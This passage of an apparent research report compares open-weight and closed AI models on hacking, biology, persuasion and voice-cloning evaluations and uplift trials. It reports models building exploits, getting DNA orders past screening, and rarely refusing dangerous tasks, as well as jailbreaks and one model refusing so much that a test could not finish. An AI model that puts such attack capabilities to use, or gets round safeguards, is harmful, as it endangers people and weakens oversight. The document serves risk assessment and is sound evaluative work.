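### Why the lead is less concentrated in video

More companies are close to the frontier in video than in text. Versions of one Google model hold the first three places on Arena's text-to-video ranking, but models from eight other companies hold the next nine, all within 85 points of the leader. Chinese companies held five of the top ten places on Artificial Analysis' text-to-video ranking in February, according to Asia Society's *Cinematic Sovereignty*. Image generation looks more concentrated, at least on the February scores, where OpenAI and Google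 were clearly ahead of every other company.

The modest size of video models is probably the main reason. MAGI-2 has 480 billion parameters but uses only about 28 billion for each token, and Sand.ai trained it on 4 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per active parameter per token, which gives about 7 × 10^23 for MAGI-2. The same rule gives about 8 × 10^24, or twelve times as many, for Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight text model from 2024 that trained on 18 trillion tokens.

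The rule leaves out the computation needed to relate every token in a long video to every other token, and counting it could raise MAGI-2's figure several times over. Even then, the first stage of its training probably took no more computation than the same stage for a text model two years older. A start-up can afford that much, since Sand.ai raised $200 million in November, its third round of the year, according to DoNews. Far larger sums go into frontier text models.

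Training data seems to be less of an obstacle than one might expect. Google, ByteDance and Kuaishou should have an advantage because they run huge video platforms, but Black Forest Labs trained FLUX 3 on tens of millions of hours of video without owning one. 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026) reports that Sand.ai labelled about a billion training samples in three weeks. Sand.ai also sells MAGI-2's output for half a yuan a second, a little over $4 a minute, so a newcomer can compete on price as well as quality.

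The effect of copyright is harder to predict. If courts make developers pay for film footage, companies rich enough to sign deals like Disney's with OpenAI will gain an advantage. For now the lawsuits mainly restrict people who obey licences, as H3's American exclusion does.

The leading models' advantage could still grow in longer videos, as it can in long text tasks. Suppose one model spoils 1% of the seconds it generates and another spoils 2%, with each second independent. The better model produces a flawless ten-second clip 90% of the time and the weaker one 82%, a difference that many voters would hardly notice. For a one-minute clip, the figures are 55% and 30%. An open-weight model that can make longer videos may also be too big for a home computer. At one byte per parameter, MAGI-2 would take up 480 GB, more than eleven times the size of the H3 files, so most people would have to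 rent it even if Sand.ai published the weights.

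## Tests of dangerous skills: cyberattack and biology

General indexes don't measure skill at crime, so governments and security companies also test hacking and biology directly. In most of their 2026 hacking results, the best open-weight model is four to seven months behind the closed frontier. There are too few biology results to estimate the lag reliably.

### Short tasks and a long attack

In July 2026 AISI published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models at hacking, using two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as breaking into a website, defeating weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 someone with one to three years in the field, 19 someone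 with three to ten years, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. This was true at all four levels of difficulty, but the expert level had only eight tasks, so reliably solving one more would raise a model's score there by 12.5 points. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and up to 50 million tokens per task, and found the same closest matches.

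The second test was an attack on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to work through a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gave each run up to 100 million tokens and averaged ten runs for most models. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not itself been at the frontier of hacking. V4-Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the frontier on this test, so AISI's headline range of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

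AISI treats the long attack as weaker evidence because AISI has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. When a model stalls, AISI also can't tell whether the next step is too hard or the model has lost track of a long plan. AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune its set-up to maximize their performance.

The lag has narrowed since January to September 2025, when newly released open-weight models were six to ten months behind. AISI warns that the narrowing may not last. Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, were among the largest advances in hacking AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023, and GLM-5.2 only matched models from before them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (plausible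 range three to 13). If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind that trend, they will match Mythos Preview 11 to 14 months after its release, between March and June 2027.

### Do other testers agree?

The American government's tests of GLM-5.2 gave almost the same result. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, although its overall ability was closer to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, placed the model in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

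Another way to measure hacking ability is by how long a task would take a human professional. According to AgentLab's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the best closed models of early 2026 succeeded half the time on tasks that take an expert just over three hours. GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, was 5.7 months behind. The length of task that the best models can manage has also been doubling every 5.7 months, so the closed models could handle tasks about twice as long as GLM-5 could.

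In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The estimate uses Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, which combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks using a version of the method behind its general index. The June version of the Cyber ECI included AISI's short tasks and two of its simulated networks, so the two organisations' similar estimates are not fully independent.

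| Tester | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | 70 short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 |
| AISI | 32-step attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| AISI | 32-step attack | DeepSeek V4-Pro | More than 7 |
| CAISI | Combined hacking score | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| Study summarised by AgentLab | Length of task | GLM-5 | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI | Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

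The estimates are close, given how different the testers' methods were. The newest estimate is no lower than AISI's, so there is no sign that the lag kept shrinking after July, but the estimates aren't comparable enough to show that it grew.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Some private testers have put open-weight models much closer to the frontier. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that in tests by two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, GLM-5.2 was on a par with leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use. The government tests focus more on exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into a break-in.

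Closed models seem to have a smaller advantage at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Companies that used Mythos Preview to check their own software reported a huge rise in serious vulnerabilities in April and May 2026, but Epoch AI points out that they were also spending far more on the search. The start-up AISLE claims that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms when it examined curl, heavily checked software whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners.

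The same division appears in Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August that it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, against 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5.

In CyberGym, a model reads a description of an old flaw in a program and has to write code that makes the program crash. Epoch AI suspects that the best models have nearly reached the highest possible score, partly because some descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw. Models that tie on such a test can therefore differ greatly in skill. Z.ai also ran GLM-5.3 at maximum effort and without a time limit, according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*.

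ExploitBench leaves more room for scores to rise. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and awards credit for 16 milestones. These range from reproducing a crash to arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code they choose and can give them control of the target.

Comparing scores from different testers is risky, even on ExploitBench. CAISI's report of 8 July gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4%, while its joint assessment with AISI later that month gave 24%. The discrepancy is bigger for the Mythos models. CAISI measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview, while Z.ai listed 78.0% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as only modestly better at this kind of work. The two figures probably come from different set-ups, so GLM-5.3's 54.4% doesn't show that it had almost caught up with Mythos Preview.

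Independent testing has contradicted Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 falls between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. On CAISI's private PortBench test, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 and scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Opus 4.8. Coding and hacking are different skills, but they overlap because exploits are programs, and a developer that selects flattering benchmarks for coding may also do so for hacking.

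GLM-5.3 could still do harm. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai considered the model capable enough to delay publishing its weights by two weeks. In October Epoch AI tested it on Firefox security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users in an update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and a victim would only have needed to click once. The fixes showed the model where the flaws were, but the target was current, widely used software rather than an exercise. This is the clearest evidence here that an open-weight model can build exploits that could harm real users.

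### Kimi K3 in long attacks

Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the frontier. It scored 32% on ExploitBench in tests by UK AISI and CAISI. It never achieved arbitrary code execution in 41 attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 20 of 41.

On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished all 32 steps in one of its ten runs, so it averaged only about step 15 in the other nine. Four closed models sold to the public had already completed the attack, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten.

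K3 succeeded in one of ten runs, which is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The result does show that at least one open-weight model can now complete the full attack.

Irregular also found that open-weight models have begun to succeed but still trail closed ones. Its CyScenarioBench tests multi-stage attacks, and at the end of 2025 every publicly evaluated model scored zero on it. Closed models began to solve parts of it in early 2026. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to do so. By June, however, the closed models Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 were already completing 16.6% and 36.7% of the runs, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. Neither K3 nor GLM-5.2 solved any of Irregular's hardest tests, in which a model must research flaws in real systems with no set path.

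Irregular attributes the gap more to reliability (maintaining a coherent plan, recovering from mistakes and turning partial progress into a finished attack) than to missing knowledge of security. If that is right, open-weight models may reach many hacking milestones within a few months of closed ones but still be much less reliable when they do. These tests covered only K3 and may understate what its successor, K3.1 Pro, can do.

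### Cheaper attempts and fewer refusals

AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but an attacker is more likely to have a fixed sum of money. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, AISI calculated these average costs:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

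These costs use the developers' own list prices, although AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts.

One full run of The Last Ones with Opus 4.5 costs $85, enough for about 71 runs with V4-Pro. Extra computation can make a large difference. According to AgentLab's summary, letting GPT-5.3 Codex retry its failures with up to 10 million tokens raised the length of task it completed half the time from 3.1 hours to 10.5. But 71 runs that all stall at the same step achieve no more than one. The savings matter most to someone attacking thousands of weak targets, because $9 a task is trivial to someone after a single valuable network.

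Models also refuse some requests, so the public can't always get them to do everything they are capable of. CAISI switched off the American models' filters before measuring their ability, but ordinary customers use those models with the filters on. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests CAISI sent it with an openly criminal purpose. But it never refused to build an exploit in ten ExploitBench tasks, which did not state a malicious aim. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks either.

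The nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at hacking and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dangerous tasks, while Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test. For someone without special access, a slightly weaker model that always complies may be more useful than a stronger one that usually refuses.

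That advantage depends on how well the closed models' safeguards hold. The Next Web also reports that another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked generally on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Refusals offer even less protection in an open-weight model, because users can remove them.

### Biology: from gpt-oss to the models of 2026

In August 2025, when OpenAI was deciding whether to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models, it tested what a determined group might turn them into, as well as how they behaved by default. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and compared the results with other models.

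Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not advance the open-weight frontier by much. OpenAI said these findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI compared its model with other open-weight models to judge marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. This helps in judging one release, but it can miss the combined effect of many. If five developers in turn each publish a model 4 points better than the last, each adds little, but the baseline rises 20 points. OpenAI was also assessing its own product, and it compared that product with the models of August 2025.

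Closed models have since become much stronger in biology. The research organisation SecureBio tests them on questions that require practical laboratory knowledge and compares their scores with those of human specialists. SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 scored 52% on its virology test in April 2026, higher than any specialist had. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found in June that the next model beat every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests.

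There is less evidence on open-weight models of similar age. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. On FrontierScience, a broader test that also covers physics and chemistry, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 79.0%, a gap not much larger than the margins of error.

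*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct comparison. It tested eight models on three computer-based tasks: designing pieces of DNA that would fit together, getting a DNA order past the screening that sellers use to catch dangerous sequences, and programming a laboratory robot. Each model attempted each task ten times. The table shows average scores, as percentages, for four of the models and for human experts.

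| | Weights | DNA design | Getting past screening | Robot programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Closed | 94 | 78 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 91 | Refused | 73 |
| Qwen3.5 | Published | 76 | 57 | 57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Published | 75 | 44 | 73 |
| Human experts | – | 33 | 22 | 20 |

Both open-weight models scored above the average expert and below Gemini on every task. The scores can't be converted into a time lag, because how the open-weight models compare with Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, depends on the task. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96% at DNA design, well above both, but only 39% at getting past screening, below both.

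The experts were biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience, and each had up to five hours per task without AI help. They also had to write code, which is not how most of them normally design DNA. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the format probably held the experts back, and only nine to 13 people completed each task. The results show that open-weight models are good at the programming side of biology, but they are weaker evidence that the models know more biology than an expert.

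On the screening task, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused every time, while the two open-weight models rarely refused. Gemini, a closed model, also refused little and got the highest score. On this task, which developer made the model mattered more than whether its weights were published.

Biologists might also use specialised AI tools alongside language models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, cites a 2025 assessment of 57 such tools by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe. Of the tools classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. Restricting general-purpose chatbots would leave those tools available. The gap between proprietary and open systems could widen as the best training data becomes more valuable, and NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) predicts that data shortages will favour proprietary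 systems.

### What is missing without defenders or a laboratory

The Last Ones has no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Its designers also put a path through the network and gave the model a way in. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it and supplies the initial access. The test doesn't show how K3 would fare against a well-defended network, such as a bank's.

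Defenders would also widen the gap between models. Suppose one model succeeds on 10% of its attempts and another on 70%, close to the results for K3 and the best closed model. Without defenders, both eventually succeed, the weaker model after an average of ten attempts and the stronger after fewer than two. If defenders have a 50% chance of noticing each failure and shutting the attacker out permanently, the weaker model succeeds against only 18% of targets and the stronger one against 82%, so an attacker can no longer make up for an unreliable model by spending cheap tokens on more attempts.

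Tests can also underestimate the danger. The models AISI tested worked alone, but a skilled criminal could step in when a model got stuck at step 11. A model that fails to complete an attack may still save that person days of work, and only trials with human participants can measure that help.

Biology has a further obstacle, because someone has to make the designs work with real materials. Liu and colleagues tested this step on one harmless task, assembling DNA. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs for a laboratory robot, while a person prepared the materials and passed error messages back to the model. All three experiments assembled the DNA correctly, a higher success rate than in simulation, probably because the model could correct its errors before the final run. But the task used a standard commercial kit and a familiar procedure.

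A method that works in a computer test can also be hard to use in practice. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards found a known way past one commercial screening program in most of its attempts, but SecureBio judged that the method would be inconvenient for a criminal to carry out. The version with safeguards refused the task.

A high score on a computer test can matter without making an attack likely. Suppose a project needs a correct design and then successful laboratory work, and a novice has a 30% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second. The chance of completing both is 1.5%. A model that raises the chance of a correct design to 90% triples the overall chance, but only to 4.5%. If the model also raised the chance of successful laboratory work to 20%, the overall chance would be 18%. The tests that developers can run quickly on a computer measure the design step, while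 most of the remaining difficulty is in the laboratory work.

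## Experiments with people: how much a better model adds

An offender working with a model may do better than the model's test scores suggest, by supplying what it lacks, or may do worse, by misunderstanding its answers. Researchers use uplift trials to measure what a person and a model achieve together.

### How an uplift trial works

The organisers of these experiments recruit people who resemble a possible offender, often novices, and assign them to groups at random. One group gets a model, and the comparison group gets only ordinary internet access, which Anthropic chose for its own trials because it is the easiest alternative to obtain. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in ability and diligence, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the model. The organisers can't let volunteers build a weapon, so they measure a stand-in for harm, such as growing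 a harmless virus, writing a plan for experts to grade, or changing a stranger's opinion.

Comparing people who use a model with people who use only the internet shows whether AI helps at all. To measure marginal risk, a trial also needs a group that uses a model people can already get. Suppose 10% of participants succeed with the internet alone, 30% with an existing free model and 33% with a new one. Participants with the new model are 3.3 times as likely to succeed as those with only the internet, but only 1.1 times as likely as those with the free model. A developer deciding whether to publish the new model's weights needs the comparison with the free model, while a government asking how much AI has changed the danger needs the comparison with the internet.

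### Biology: better plans, little change at the bench

The largest public laboratory trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Participants attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. A randomly chosen 77 got access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, while the other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group, so participants had to work out the methods and choose the right materials themselves.

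Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core tasks. One of the models, OpenAI's o3, had outscored 94% of virology experts on questions from their own specialities, according to METR (2026).

The models did seem to help people get further. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a gap that chance alone would produce about 6% of the time. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that a model makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

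So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of finishing, from 6.6% to about 12% of participants, a trial of this size would have detected the change only 36% of the time. By a standard formula, detecting it reliably would take roughly 400 people in each group. A trial comparing this year's model with last year's would usually need more people, because the difference is likely to be smaller.

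The result surprised specialists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the trial, who predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would finish. Logs from the trial show that the models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which may explain why they helped less than expected. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

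An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had ten participants. The half who had access to a model did somewhat better, but the sample is too small to show much.

Models helped novices far more on written and computer-based problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices such problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models from the first half of 2025 were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (plausible range 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. Most said safeguards gave them little trouble. The evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because the same ten people supplied the answers for six of the eight sets of tasks,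 alternating between having a model and not having one.

AISI found a similar effect on planning. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those with only the internet. AISI's internal studies also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, a more worrying result than that of Hong and colleagues. The results may differ because of the tasks chosen or how much help participants had beyond the model.

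In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models alone often scored higher than novices using them, because the novices failed to get or recognise the models' best answers. A stronger model may therefore help novices less than its test scores suggest until it takes less skill to use.

### Stronger models against weaker ones

Trials that compare models with each other are smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's 2025 results for two models of the same generation. Participants' results were 2.53 times as good with the larger Opus 4 as with the internet, and 1.70 times as good with the smaller Sonnet 4. In a 2024 OpenAI trial with 100 experts and students, GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage. This ranking suggests that better models help more with planning, but the trials set different tasks, and Anthropic's ratios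 come without a statistical test.

Anthropic later compared successive models by asking biologists with doctorates, but no background in weapons, to spend up to 16 hours writing a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Protocols averaged 5.6 critical failures with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6, and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview group did significantly better than an internet-only group, but none of its members wrote a complete protocol.

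Each group with a model had only 10 to 12 people, and the internet-only group had six. The Opus 4.5 group could spread the work over four days rather than three, which may be why the group with the newer Opus 4.6 did worse. The fairest comparison is between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, whose users worked under the same conditions. Users of Mythos Preview, the stronger model, had about a third fewer critical failures.

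Whether removing a third of the failures matters depends on how many remain. If the 18 possible failures were independent and equally likely, which is unrealistic, a protocol averaging 6.6 failures would be flawless about 0.03% of the time, and one averaging 4.3 about 0.7% of the time. The better model would make a flawless protocol 27 times as likely, but almost every protocol would still fail. At an average of 1.8 failures, which Anthropic treats as the level of concern, about 15% would be flawless. On a task like this, steady improvements in the model could make little practical difference for years and then a large one within one or two model generations.

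A strong model can already replace some specialist knowledge when skilled people use it. In an exercise on protecting rice from an imaginary engineered fungus, Anthropic paired biologists with experts in using language models. With Mythos 5, two of the three teams built around general microbiologists beat all three teams with plant-disease specialists. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the specialists came out slightly ahead, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart. No team worked without a model, so the exercises can't show how much the models helped. Biology experts who had tested both models for dangerous uses rated Mythos 5.1 equal to or below Mythos 5.

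All five teams of non-experts who used Mythos 5 to plan a biological attack produced plans with critical gaps. Testers of Mythos 5.1 noticed that users who knew enough to challenge the model caught its errors, while the others carried them forward. Consistent with this, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices.

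Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial designed to measure the marginal risk of releasing an open-weight model. Before publishing Beam's weights, the company gave Beam to ten novices and Kimi K3 to ten other novices. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. The averages were 6.6 for Kimi and 0.4 for Beam, but one Kimi user scored 56, which was 85% of that group's total.

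Reflection AI concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it had no internet-only group. Its task also can't show a difference between two similar models, since 17 of 20 people scored zero. The person who scored 56 may matter more than the median, because biosecurity experts worry about rare successes. But with ten people per group, the trial can't show whether Kimi K3 caused that score or the person was unusually able.

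### Persuasion: later training counts for more than size

Persuasion experiments can recruit far more people because conversations are cheap and harmless. The largest come from AISI and four universities. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that averaged about nine minutes. The comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

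A conversation moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points. The table shows how much various changes added to that effect.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much training compute | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies, open-weight Llama models | 2.3 |
| The same method, closed models | 0.6 |
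| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

Larger models tended to be more persuasive, but later training and the instructions in the prompt could make a bigger difference than size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are thought to be much larger. The researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness among models that their developers had trained for conversation.

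A small open-weight model could match a frontier one at persuasion with help from a second model. At each turn, Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a scoring model picked the one it rated most likely to persuade. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, at least level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. That version had used an estimated 50 times as much training compute. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase, the extra compute would add about 2.7 points, so the method roughly made up for the difference in training compute.

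Hackenburg said in a University of Oxford announcement that fine-tuning can make tiny, publicly available models as persuasive as the largest closed ones, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. Fine-tuning Llama on successful conversations brought no significant gain. The improvement came from the scoring model, a version of GPT-4o trained on more than 56,000 conversations with real people. Open-weight models have since passed GPT-4o on general benchmarks, so a propagandist could probably build a scoring model without OpenAI, but would still need records of what changes people's minds. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o also remained about 3 points ahead of the small model's best result.

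The most persuasive settings often produced less accurate claims. When researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts in its arguments, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. A company might avoid that setting to protect its reputation, but a propagandist has no reason to.

Other experiments suggest that general ability matters more. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that a model's general capability correlates strongly with its success at changing opinions on nine controversial topics, and that reasoning models did better than others. But more capable models usually also have better later training, and a correlation can't separate the two effects. Hackenburg and colleagues could separate them for some models because they gave open-weight models of different sizes the same later training.

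AI can already persuade better than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that ordinary British volunteers shifted opinions on policy by 4.7 points, and AI shifted them by 8.2 points more. Volunteers selected through a four-round tournament shifted opinions by 7.2 points, 5.6 fewer than AI. Someone replacing human propagandists therefore doesn't need the best available model to improve on them, although a better one may still add a few points.

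These results may not carry over to fraud. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that earlier work mostly covered public policy and used samples from Britain and the United States. A participant loses nothing by agreeing a little more with a statement about taxes, unlike someone who sends money to a stranger. Participants are also paid to sit through arguments that most people would ignore.

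### Cloned voices

Voice cloning is closer to the point where better quality stops mattering. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), listeners thought a cloned voice and the real one were the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

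Even a perfect clone could raise that 80% only to 100%, making success at most 1.25 times as likely. The study appeared in March 2025, so the voices came from generators now well over a year and a half old. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* also tested whether AI voices sound more human than real ones, and did not find that they do. Clones could still improve in that way, but a scammer only needs to sound as real as the person they are imitating.

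That second study used voices from ElevenLabs, a closed service, so it doesn't directly show that a free model such as Chatterbox would work as well. A mother may also know her son's voice better than a volunteer knows a stranger's, but the volunteer, unlike a frightened parent on a bad line, is listening for fakes.

### Hacking with a person's help

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used a system of AI agents on puzzles from a national competition. The agents let the student try many strategies quickly. The study had one participant and no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the result came from the model or whether a stronger model would have changed it.

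The automated tests still suggest how a person might change the comparison between models. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and a weaker model gets stuck on one step in ten while a stronger one gets stuck on one in thirty. A novice who can't get a stuck model going again would complete the attack 3% of the time with the weaker model and 34% with the stronger. An expert who always can would complete it with either model, stepping in about three times with the weaker and once with the stronger.

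In this example, the novice's success depends on the quality of the model, while a better model only saves the expert some work. Restricting the strongest models would therefore hinder novices more than experts, unless the attack is so hard that the expert gets stuck too. A trial could test this by having novices and professionals attempt the same attack with an open-weight model, a frontier model or no model.

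### A capability threshold for each harm

These results are easier to compare if each kind of harm has a capability threshold, the level at which a model gives a typical offender a 50% chance of success. Suppose the chance of success follows the same curve that Epoch AI uses for benchmarks, with the threshold in place of a benchmark's difficulty. The table uses a slope of 0.2, about the same as for the ARC-AGI puzzles. It compares a free model with one 8 ECI points stronger, the gap that Edwards and Emberson measured between open-weight and closed models in early 2026. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real crime.

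| Free model's capability | Success with the free model | Success with the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 30 points below the threshold | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| At the threshold | 50% | 83% |
| 15 points above the threshold | 95% | 99% |

The stronger model adds most near the threshold and little far above or below it. A trial can therefore find no difference between two models either because the weaker one is good enough and almost everyone succeeds, or because neither is good enough yet and almost everyone fails, as in Reflection AI's trial. In the second case, a later model might be good enough.

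Voice cloning fits the pattern well, since older generators already fool most listeners. Persuasion fits only partly. Modest models already persuade better than people do, but larger models were more persuasive across the range that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, so there is no clear level beyond which a better model stops helping.

The evidence that model quality decides the outcome of long expert tasks is suggestive but not strong. Mythos Preview reduced critical failures in virus protocols, but the groups tested were small and the plans still failed. In the laboratory, the user's manual skill and judgment may limit success more than the model does, in which case a better chatbot alone would not be enough. The gap between open-weight and closed models is clearest in hacking, but testers measured it without people helping the models.

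The threshold also depends on who uses the model and what the victim does. A skilled biologist needs less from a model than a novice does. Even a perfect voice clone is much less useful against a family that has agreed to hang up and call back on a known number.

The trials also lag behind the models. If the frontier has kept rising by 14 ECI points a year, the best models of December 2026 score nearly 20 points higher than those that Hong and colleagues tested in the summer of 2025. By the time they published, in February 2026, open-weight models had probably caught up with the tested ones on general benchmarks, so the trial had become a rough guide to what anyone could download. The persuasion experiments ended even earlier, in May 2025. Developers can test newer models because they have access before release, but their trials have been much smaller. Reflection AI says it has begun laboratory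 trials for its more capable models.

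## Records of misuse: which models offenders use

Unlike participants in an experiment, offenders choose their own models, and they care about price, convenience and the risk of detection as well as ability. Evidence of their choices comes from developers that catch customers misusing a model, from files that careless criminals leave exposed online, and from the fakes that reach victims. Most of this evidence is less likely to cover users of open-weight models than users of closed ones.

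### Why closed models dominate the record

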